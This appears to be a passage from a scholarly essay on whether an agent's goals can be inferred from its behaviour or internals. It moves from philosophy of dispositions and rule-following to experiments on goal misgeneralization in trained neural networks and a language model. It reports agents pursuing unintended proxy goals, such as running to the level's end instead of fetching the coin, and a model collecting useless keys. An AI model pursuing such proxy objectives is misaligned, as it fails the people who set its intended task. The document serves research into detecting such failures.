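Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which revealing one fact would distinguish between two goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice stays in and makes him show his cards. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that his hand is better. If she could see that Bob's hand was weaker, she would stay in if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted to flatter him. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this conclusion relies on assumptions about Alice's rationality. Showing her Bob's hand separates the two goals only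 if she acts sensibly on what she sees.

### What behaviour can still rule out

Bellot and colleagues calculate how uncertain a system's behaviour in a new environment remains when its objective is known but its beliefs are not. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments while a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at the improved value. The system's preference gap is the average outcome it expects from treatment 1 minus the average it expects from treatment 0. If the gap is positive, the system will prescribe treatment 1.

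Among ordinary patients, 40 per cent already have the improved blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them. All of this 40 per cent do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The system will predict this if it has correctly learnt the effects of each treatment on ordinary patients. The data do not show what it predicts for the other 60 per cent. At one extreme, it predicts that all of them will do well on treatment 0 and badly on treatment 1, and the gap is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. At the other, it predicts the reverse, and the gap is (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8.

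Since the range includes both negative and positive values, an observer who saw the system switch to treatment 0 could not conclude that it was pursuing something other than helping patients. If 90 per cent of ordinary patients already had the improved blood pressure and did equally well on each treatment, the lowest possible gap would instead be 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, so a system that prescribed treatment 0 would have to be pursuing another objective, choosing badly or mistaken about ordinary patients.

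Bellot and colleagues also weaken their assumptions:

| Assumption about the system | Possible preference gap |
|---|---|
| Its beliefs about ordinary patients are correct | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Its probabilities for ordinary patients may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90 per cent of cases where the patient's outcome is good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| It pursues something with no known relation to the outcome | −1 to 1 |

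They estimated the second range by random sampling, so the true range may be slightly wider. For the third, they treat the system as pursuing a different objective from the one the doctors measure. This range is still informative because the proxy has to agree with the real outcome most of the time. For imperfect choices, they suppose that the system reliably rejects the worse option only when the gap exceeds some margin. A gap of at least 0.35 would then be enough to predict treatment 1 if the margin were 0.2, but not if it were 0.4.

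More perturbations help when the system is known to understand them. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range can narrow if the system also has correct beliefs about environments in which someone has already fixed some of the relevant variables. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and nobody knows how, the range is again −1 to 1, so no choice it makes would count against any objective of this kind.

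### Scoring a goal by the choices it predicts

An observer who cannot rule goals out can still compare how well each one predicts the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues do this with maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure on which a mouse that went toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time scored 0.19. For each level of success a system could have at a candidate goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from perfect pursuit to pure chance, with no assumption about the mistakes beyond how much they reduce success. The score comes from the policy that best predicts what the system does.

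Suppose the candidate goal gives the mouse a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The most random policies then go toward the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how strongly the mouse's choices follow the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random. At β = 0.69 it goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, which matches the mouse exactly. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing:

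(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

The opposite goal, avoiding the cheese, gets the same score. A negative β describes a system that tends to choose the worse option, so a cheese-avoider with β = −0.69 also goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair with some noise added. MacDermott and colleagues accept the tie because their measure concerns how unlikely it is that a system's results with respect to a goal are accidental, and consistently bad results are not accidental either. They mention that making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance would break the tie. Avoiding cheese would then score −0.19. That adjustment again depends on the assumption that pursuing something means tending to succeed at it.

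If the observer has a class of candidate goals, the measure takes the highest score in the class. When several candidates share that score, the measure shows that some goal in the class predicts the behaviour well but does not determine which one.

The measure also calculates the value of each option from how the environment actually behaves, not from what the system believes. Suppose cold and warm nights are equally likely, but the second mouse, which values cheese equally on all nights, expects more cold ones and so always pulls the left lever. The two levers are in fact equally good under the mouse's true goal, so that goal predicts random choices and scores 0. The false candidate, that cheese is worth twice as much in the cold, predicts the left lever and gets the maximum score of 0.69.

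Suppose the experimenter now makes 60 per cent of nights warm and the mouse learns this. It switches to the right lever, and its true goal scores 0.69. Under the false candidate, the left lever is still better, but with a negative β this candidate also predicts the right lever perfectly, so it scores 0.69 too. The true goal scores higher than the false one only in the version with negative scores.

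## Which circumstances the test should cover

A dung beetle shapes a ball of dung and rolls it away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe how firmly it keeps to its course. Stones, bushes and an experimenter's hand divert it only briefly, because it steers by polarised light in the sky. But when researchers fitted beetles with head shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

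If we test the beetle only with obstacles, we will conclude that it steers away from the pile, but adding shields will show that it sometimes doesn't. Every system stops steering under some perturbation, so any claim about its goal has to specify a range of circumstances. Leaving out the shields because they stop the beetle from doing what it is trying to do assumes we already know its goal. If nobody can choose the range without knowing the goal, we cannot use the test to discover the goal.

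### A target and its basin

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small set of states, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint accepts that a ball in a valley qualifies, though only weakly. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system withstand more kinds of disturbance, because the robot could lift the ball over a barrier. Billiard balls do not qualify, because nudging one changes where they come to rest.

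Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess *x*, calculates the slope of (*x*² − 2)² at that point, moves the guess downhill, and repeats. Someone can overwrite the guess while the program is running and it will still arrive at √2. Flint gives the target as √2 and the basin as every number the computer can store. That basin is too wide, because −√2 also makes the function zero. Suppose each step moves the guess by a hundredth of the slope:

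| Starting guesses | Where the program ends up | Smallest target set |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 5 | 1.414 | √2 |
| −5 to 5, except 0 | 1.414 or −1.414 | √2 and −√2 |
| −5 to 5 | 1.414, −1.414 or 0 | √2, −√2 and 0 |
| −10 to 10 | Ever larger numbers, from some guesses | None |

A guess of 0 stays where it is because the slope there is zero. From a guess of 10, every step overshoots by more than the last.

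The program is the same in every row, but the target changes with the basin. In the first row, √2 alone qualifies, and so does the pair of roots. Adding negative guesses rules out √2 alone and leaves the pair. But whether someone includes negative guesses in the range depends on what they think the goal is. Someone who thinks the program is for finding the positive root will call a negative guess a misuse, while someone who thinks either root will do will call it an ordinary starting point.

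Comparing sizes does not help to choose between them, because both the basin and the target double from the first row to the second. The size of the basin also depends on how the system is described. A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that an observer can enlarge the basin by including irrelevant variables. Suppose the computer also has a counter that can start at any of a thousand values and resets to zero at every step. Including the counter makes the basin a thousand times larger but leaves the target the same size.

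### Changing a goal by testing it

Some perturbations reveal a system's goal, while others give it a new one. If a barrier is put in front of Flint's ball, the robot lifts the ball over it, which is evidence of where the robot is taking the ball. Cutting a wire stops the robot, and reversing a sign in its code makes it take the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. An experimenter who didn't know the code would see only that the ball went to the bottom after one disturbance and to the top after another.

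She might count only changes to a system's surroundings, and treat changes inside it, such as damage or retraining, as producing a different system. This works for the robot but not for persuasion, which reaches a person the same way as any other information. Suppose a woman walks to the station every weekday. One morning a neighbour tells her that the trains have stopped, and she takes a bus to the office. Another morning the neighbour persuades her to take the day off, and she goes to the park. Taking the bus shows that she was trying to get to work, whereas she went to the park because the neighbour had given her a different goal.

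An observer could distinguish these cases with further perturbations. If the buses had stopped too, the woman would have looked for a taxi on the first morning but would have had no use for one on the second. The observer can test whether the woman's goal was to get to work, without knowing the answer in advance, by working out what someone with that goal would do after each piece of news. The observer can test other candidate goals in the same way. However, someone could still defend a failed candidate by claiming that the woman's goal changed at exactly the moment when her behaviour stopped fitting it.

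Damage is similarly ambiguous. If a beetle with an injured eye stays near the pile, it may have lost either the ability or the desire to leave. But changing what an animal wants is sometimes useful. Adams and Dickinson made their rats averse to one kind of food to find out whether the rats had been pressing the lever to get it.

A harder problem arises when the test changes the thing being tested. In one case from Martin's *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), a device called a fink cuts the power to a live wire when a conductor touches it. In the reverse case, which Hájek discusses in *Minkish dispositions*, the device is connected to a dead wire and makes it live for as long as a conductor touches it. Touching the two wires to find out which was live would give the wrong answer for both.

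People's goals, like either wire, can change when they are tested. Suppose a man resolves to give up smoking, and his resolve lasts until someone offers him a cigarette. If an experimenter offered him one, he would smoke it, but it would be wrong to conclude that he had never been trying to stop. Or suppose a woman with no particular wish to help strangers sees a child fall into a canal, and the wish forms as she runs to the edge. Her jump shows only what she wanted once the child was in the water.

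In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis deals with finks by holding only the relevant inner property fixed. He doesn't hold everything inside the object fixed, because a fragile glass that couldn't bend or vibrate when struck wouldn't break. Similarly, the smoker's resolve has to stay the same while his awareness of the cigarette changes. An experimenter who cannot tell which of the smoker's inner states is the resolve gains nothing by predicting that he will refuse "provided he still has the goal of refusing", because nearly everyone would refuse under that condition.

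It also matters where the interference comes from. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who will make a fragile glass unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. The glass is identical to others from the same factory, so Lewis counts it as fragile. An experimenter could confirm this by testing the glass away from the sorcerer, but she can't separate the smoker from his own craving. When the interference comes from inside, Lewis accepts that a thing can have two opposite dispositions at once.

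### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that no range of circumstances is enough. It concerns what people mean by their words. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). A sceptic replies that she has always used "plus" to mean "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both addition and quus.

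One natural answer is that she meant plus because she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. This is the counterfactual test applied to meaning, and Kripke makes three objections to it:

1. Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, so there is no answer that she is disposed to give. The sceptic can redefine quus to match plus for every sum she could manage and to give 5 for the rest.
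2. Her dispositions include mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, and her dispositions determine what she means, then her wrong answers are correct answers to some other function.
3. Ideal conditions do not help. Nobody knows what a person with unlimited memory and time would say. If "ideal" means whatever conditions would lead her to give the sum, the account assumes that she means addition.

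All three objections apply to goals. A beetle's goal might be to get away from the pile, or it might be to get away for the first hundred kilometres and then come back. These goals are not behaviourally equivalent, because they require different behaviour after a hundred kilometres. But no beetle could roll a ball that far, so no experiment on beetles could distinguish them. The opening argument's first premise holds here, but its second fails because there is no fact about what a beetle would do at that distance. This doesn't matter for predicting beetles, but it would matter to someone who planned to give a system far greater powers and wanted to know what it would do with them.

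Mistakes cause more trouble in practice. "Leave the pile when the sky is visible and wander about otherwise" fits a beetle's dispositions better than "leave the pile", because it also covers beetles whose head shields block their view of the sky. To call the wandering a failure, we need to count a clear view of the sky as an ideal condition. If we chose that condition because beetles get away in it, we have again used the goal to choose which circumstances the test covers, even though the condition doesn't mention the pile and so looks neutral.

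Simon Blackburn replied to the first objection in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984). He argued that every disposition covers more cases than anyone could test. A fragile glass, for example, would break against countless surfaces it will never reach. For a very long sum, the answer a person is disposed to accept is the one she would reach by repeating procedures she already uses, such as adding two digits and carrying. The same reasoning applies to a beetle. At each metre it is disposed to continue on its bearing, and repeating this a hundred thousand times never brings it back. This seems a good reason to reject the hundred-kilometre goal, although it assumes that the beetle would still be disposed to continue when exhausted. The reply doesn't solve the problem of mistakes, because repeating a faulty procedure repeats the fault.

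John Heil and Martin used Martin's examples to answer Kripke in 1998. They argued that if a wire can be live even though it would carry no current when touched, a person can be disposed to add even though she would not produce the sum of two enormous numbers. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird objected in 2008 that whatever stops her is a lasting part of her, unlike the machine attached to the wire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* calls their critique powerful. Someone who agrees with Lewis that a thing can have opposite dispositions may find it less powerful, but would still need a reason to say that the disposition to add shows what she means and the disposition to make slips does not.

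Jared Warren's 2020 reply offers such a reason. He builds the disposition to add out of smaller ones and, to exclude slips, requires it to be stable in normal situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how anyone could describe normal situations so that they select addition from infinitely many similar functions, without presupposing that the person means addition.

For goals, this objection has an answer, because "normal" can mean the circumstances that a system usually meets. Beetles usually have a view of the sky, and we can establish that without assuming anything about their goals. But rival goals usually coincide in normal circumstances. Light and oxygen rise and fall together in Wright's lake, and most *E. coli* that swim toward galactose can feed on it. The lamp and the mutant bacteria were informative because they were abnormal. Testing a wider range of circumstances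 therefore rules out more rival goals, but makes it harder to tell whether a surprising result reflects a goal or a breakdown.

An experimenter can reduce this difficulty by testing the system's abilities separately. When a shielded beetle wanders, she can give it another sign of direction, such as a slope or a steady wind, and train it to use that sign for something else. If it can follow the sign but still doesn't leave the pile, inability becomes a less likely explanation. She must repeat this for every new kind of perturbation, and she can never be sure she has restored everything the shield took away.

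### Two goals or one with a condition

Suppose a finch feeds on open ground and flies to a hedge whenever a hawk comes within 50 metres. It may have two goals, food and safety, or one conditional goal, to get food if no hawk is near and to reach the hedge otherwise.

An experimenter can put out twice as much food. If the finch is weighing food against safety, it should let the hawk come closer before it leaves, perhaps to 30 metres. If it leaves at 50 metres however much food there is, the conditional goal is the more natural description. But a conditional goal with enough clauses can match any pattern of weighing. For example, the condition "within 50 metres, or within 30 when there is twice as much food" fits the first result.

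Lewis discusses a similar choice about whether to say that a poison is disposed to kill and an antidote masks the disposition, or that the poison is disposed to kill anyone who takes it without an antidote. He thinks this may be only a difference in book-keeping. For the finch, the choice also affects what we can predict about combinations nobody has tried. If there were three times as much food, a finch that weighs two goals should let the hawk come even closer. The list of conditions gives no prediction for that case until someone adds another clause.

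Quus is also a conditional rule, one that changes at 57. We can't rule out all conditional goals, because animals pursue different things in different circumstances. We can't accept them all either, because some conditional goal will always fit every test we have run and then differ from the obvious goal in the next one. A sensible compromise is to accept a condition only when the system has met it and changed its behaviour. The hawk meets this standard, but the number 57 doesn't. The standard only helps us make good guesses, and it will sometimes mislead us. Before anyone had seen the finch near a hawk, it would have led us to guess that food was the finch's only goal.

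### Degrees over a stated range

The range would matter less if a test did not have to end in a yes or a no. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose measuring how strongly a system steers toward a goal in a particular setting. They turn Nagel's two marks, persistence and plasticity, into numbers. Persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*),

where *N* is the number of moves the system makes, *G* is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so if it moved at random. A system that always moves closer scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. *R* depends on the setting. Near the edge of a dish, for instance, a bacterium has few ways to move except inward, so even random moves will often take it closer to food in the middle.

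Lee and McShea calculate plasticity from path length. They plot the length of each path against the distance from its start to the goal, fit a straight line and divide 1 by its slope. Plasticity is 1 if each extra centimetre of distance adds one centimetre to the path, and 0.5 if it adds two.

They tried both measures on a person who searched for a hidden heat source under a metal plate. The person moved one finger along the lines of a 17-by-9-unit grid and repeated the search 40 times with the source in different places. When the finger was between three and four units from the source, 85 of its 120 moves (71 per cent) brought it closer. Random moves would have done so 44 per cent of the time, so persistence was (0.71 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or about 0.48.

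On average, the person first felt the heat at a distance of 3.9 units. Combining the published counts gives a persistence of about 0.43 within four units of the source and 0.20 farther away. The second figure is above zero partly because the person searched methodically and tended to turn back before reaching the edge. Persistence across all moves was about 0.31. This overall figure would probably have been lower on a larger plate, even if the person had searched in the same way, because more of the moves would have been out of range of the heat. It therefore depends on the range of distances chosen, and readers can see this only if persistence is reported separately for each distance.

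Lee and McShea also analysed recordings of *E. coli* in a channel where the concentration of an attractant, which the bacteria could not use as food, rose steadily toward one end. Along most of the channel, about 52 per cent of their moves were up the gradient, which gives a persistence of only about 0.04. Their plasticity was 0.71, compared with 0.18 for the person. Lee and McShea draw little from the comparison because the two settings were so different, but they do take it as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, so goal-directedness may combine several abilities, each a matter of degree.

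Whoever uses these measures has to know where the goal is already, so the measures cannot be used to find it. In the bacteria example, Lee and McShea drew a goal line across the channel at an arbitrary point. When they moved the line farther up the gradient, plasticity fell from 0.71 to 0.50. Neither line marked anything a bacterium could detect, so an observer who took the candidate with the highest plasticity as the goal would have chosen the first line for no good reason. Persistence would not have helped her choose between the lines, because any move up the gradient brings a cell that is below both lines closer to both.

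The plasticity figures also include only the bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them. Lee and McShea doubt that this distorted the slope, but leaving out the other bacteria may have made the paths look more direct than they were, because a cell that started far away and wandered was less likely to reach the line before its recording ended.

When there are definite candidate objectives, an experimenter can still score each one under each kind of perturbation. The beetle may be getting away from the pile or keeping a constant bearing to the light. It would score well on both under an ordinary sky and badly on both with a head shield. If the experimenter put it under an artificial sky and slowly rotated the light pattern by 180 degrees, a beetle that was keeping its bearing would turn back toward the pile, and only its score for getting away would fall. The experimenter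 could report all these results without deciding whether the test should cover head shields or artificial skies.

Scores of this kind don't help when the goal changes during the test. Lee and McShea warn that their results are meaningless if the system changes in that time. For example, the smoker's persistence score would combine the weeks when he was trying to quit with the evening when he stopped trying.

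A test of how reliably a system produces a result also requires someone to choose which circumstances to include, but she can base that choice on what she wants to know. A farmer who wonders whether beetles will clear dung from a pasture in cloudy weather can take the range of conditions from local weather records, without any theory of what beetles are trying to do. She will learn how reliably the dung leaves the pile in that weather. The test won't show whether leaving the pile is the beetles' goal or a side effect of following the light, but she doesn't need to know that to answer her question.

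## Tests on trained neural networks

Researchers can retrain a neural network from the start to see whether it turns out the same, whereas they cannot rerun a beetle's life. They can also put copies of the trained network in thousands of altered environments and change the numbers inside it one at a time. Researchers who run these tests usually take an agent's objective to be whatever it steers toward after training, regardless of whether a policy that has stopped learning has an objective of its own.

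### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so getting the coin, moving right and reaching the wall were equally good candidate objectives.

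The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Counting coins can hide this result, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many of them by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent with the same kind of training collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental collection by calculating how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin may have attracted them a little, even though "move right" predicts most of what they did.

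Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall to test whether the agent's objective was to move right or to reach the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. This behavior is still consistent with either moving right or getting as far as possible from the start, because the character always starts on the left.

The critic, which estimates reward during training, produced its highest estimates when the character stood just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who had taken these estimates as the agent's objective would have reached a different conclusion and expected the agent to stop at the wall.

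Small changes to training can produce a different objective. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. Rohin Shah and others repeated the coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

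If the coin is rarely out of place during training, an agent gains little reward by pursuing it instead of always running right. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, and an agent that always runs right misses it in half of those levels. That agent loses only 0.05 per cent of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place when the levels that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. The paper proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy, which will include those distinguishing levels as long as the agent ignores the true goal.

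### Colour, shape and the green channel

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. It seemed to have learnt to pursue the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed a flaw in this comparison. The agent sees a shrunken picture of the maze, and the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze to remove this difference. It also cut computing time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, which allowed them to train over 1,000 agents. Within each experiment the agents differed only in their random seed,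 which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on.

They first trained 100 agents to find a yellow line. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before, although several had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. Agents that had agreed on the first test disagreed on the second, so agreement on one test does not show that all the training runs produced the same objective.

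Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain the split by how the picture reaches the agent. It arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, the goal in training | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
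| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that had learnt to find the line using only the green channel could not see a red one, so it would take the gem and appear to care about colour. If it were offered a green line, it would see exactly what it saw in training, so it would take the line and appear to care about shape. An agent that used only the red channel would do the opposite in each test.

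To check this explanation, the experimenters trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. About as many preferred the red line as the green line, and many had no strong preference. Agents that favoured the green line should also have favoured the gem over the red line. They tended to, but this correlation accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had probably learnt something about shape as well.

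Another result remains unexplained. A pure red line appears in only one colour channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on it to have learnt the intended goal. When these agents had to pick between a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each.

Testing the channels separately gave a finer description of the first agents' goal than "yellow things", which had been reasonable until then. But the finer description applies only to particular agents. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Testing a few of the others would not have shown that the same training could produce such an agent.

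### A language model and a useless key

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards by opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

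That agent had learnt about keys in a game where they were scarce. Arghal and colleagues gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B mazes and told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. They had not trained it, but it also went for useless keys.

Before adding keys, Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model was responding to incidental features of the grids. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, none of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. They conclude that the model's behaviour depends on task-relevant information rather than the particular layout.

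How much this rules out depends on where the goals were in the original grids. If most were on the right, a model that tended to move right would have done much worse after a reflection. But if the goals were in random positions, it would have done worse on about half the grids and better on the other half, and the differences would have cancelled out. To detect such a tendency, one would have to compare grids with goals on the right to grids with goals on the left.

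In the grids with a useless key and no door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs. It picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal, and 75 per cent of those went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues do not estimate how many non-optimal moves would have gone toward the key by chance.

In the grids with two equally short routes, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids without a key. With about 100 runs of each kind, the difference is about four runs and could easily be due to chance. The key collection rate is well above half, but half is the right comparison only if the model did not already prefer one of the routes. The results do not include how often it took the same route when there was no key on it.

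If the key did attract the model, collecting keys could be a weak second goal that decides between equally short routes but usually doesn't lead the model to take extra steps. The mouse that slightly preferred the right-hand square behaved in much the same way. The attraction could also be a habit. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learnt to associate keys with progress in games, and that it does not always suppress this association in favour of its instructions.

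The remaining possibility is that the model misread the grid and picked up the key in case it was needed to reach the goal. The prompt included an explanation of how keys open doors and the warning "You must pick up the key before you can open the door", even when the grid had no door. On the grids with two short routes, collecting the key broke no instruction, so it was not necessarily an error.

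Two changes to the prompt could help separate these explanations:

| Change to the prompt | Weak second goal | Habit | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| It states that the grid has no door | Still favours the key | Still favours the key | Ignores the key |
| It states that the run fails if the model is carrying a key | Avoids the key | Still sometimes takes the key | Avoids the key |

An experimenter could also replace the key with another useless object, to check whether any marked square attracts the model. These tests would work only if the model understood and believed the new instructions. Until someone runs them, the 17 per cent figure is weak evidence of a second goal, because the prompt gave the model a reason to think about keys.

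### Changing the network instead of the maze

An experimenter can also look for an objective inside a network. A network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers these layers compute are called activations. She can train a second program, called a probe, to decode information from the activations, such as the location of the cheese. She can also change the activations and see what the network does. Decoding can show that the information is present, but she has to change the activations to find out whether the network uses it.

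Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of Langosco and colleagues' agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the top-right corner.

The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated. Using only a few distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes separated, they predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was 71.4 per cent accurate. They describe the agent as having several goals that depend on context.

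They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, the activations followed the location of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the separation point changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent if it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze and past the real cheese.

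This is good evidence that the network uses these channels to find cheese. However, moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

It is less clear that the edits changed the agent's goal. They may have changed where the network represented the cheese as being, while the agent kept pursuing it. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to seek cheese. This would be expected if the activations represent where the cheese is and not how strongly the agent pursues it. If so, editing them is like moving the cheese, though more precise, and leaves mostly the same candidate objectives.

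Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's internal map of each grid from the model's activations. Their best probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. It usually labelled the goal square correctly, but also labelled some neighbouring squares as the goal.

Such a map could help distinguish errors from aims, because a move that is wrong in the real grid may be right on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves were right on the decoded map, which Arghal and colleagues take as evidence that many of its failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 per cent were right in the real grid, depending on its size. The model therefore often had better information than the probe had decoded.

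Chance may also explain part of the 57.9 per cent. The figure was 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like ones. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so even on a poor map, many wrong moves will look right.

The experimenters next took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and copied them into the current run. Copying them at one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where probes had decoded the map. Copying them at every layer at once did change the move, but this does not prove that the model uses the decoded information, because replacing every layer's activations for the symbols in the grid is close to showing the model a different grid. The single-layer failures do not prove that the model ignores the information either, since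 the other layers still carried the original version.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar contrast in another grid world presented as text. Editing a model's written reasoning strongly redirected its preferred actions, while editing internal representations that were easy to decode had much less effect.

An edit that changes a network's behaviour may not do so in the way it appears to. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained language models to follow a list of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then altered part of the current state inside the network but left the written text unchanged. A network that used the internal value would apply the next move to the altered state. The models did so in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent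 in another, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers also changed the next move, the result usually changed to match.

They compared this with a common steering method, which adds an average pattern of activations taken from examples of the desired behaviour. In the two cases they examined closely, the method changed the models' answers, but the added pattern was 77 times as large as the natural difference in activations in one model and 26 times in the other. At its natural size, the pattern had little effect, so the method was evidently not just recreating the activations that the model normally has at that layer when it does the task.

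Shih and colleagues conclude that an edit changes a state only if later steps of the computation use the new value as that state. A similar standard for objectives would require an edited system to pursue its new objective by whatever route the circumstances call for. An edit that only made a maze agent turn left more often would fail this standard when the new target was on the right. To check whether an edit meets the standard, an experimenter has to move the target and add obstacles, which means repeating the behavioural test on the edited system.

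*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to meeting this standard. When a language model writes a program to sort a list, it has to complete several sub-goals in turn. The study identifies attention heads, components that carry information between positions in a text, whose output can make the model carry out the same sub-goal in a different programming language. The study calls this plasticity, the term Nagel used for reaching a goal by different paths. Since the code is different in the new language, the heads cannot just be making the model repeat particular symbols. However, these sub-goals are steps in a task that someone has set, and a model can represent them without having an objective that lasts from one task to the next.

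### Can such tests be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internal states can make goal attribution objective. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model a researcher has chosen to describe it. They give the example of a mouse so close to a black hole that it will fall in whichever way it moves. Every path is then optimal for reaching the black hole, so random movement looks the same as pursuit. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the researcher sets up the model.

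Other agents make behaviour even harder to interpret. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one walks away, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

Some argue that looking inside a system does not help identify its objective, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes. They add that a system does not have to represent its whole goal. For example, a mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. They also cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task instead of representing one particular goal.

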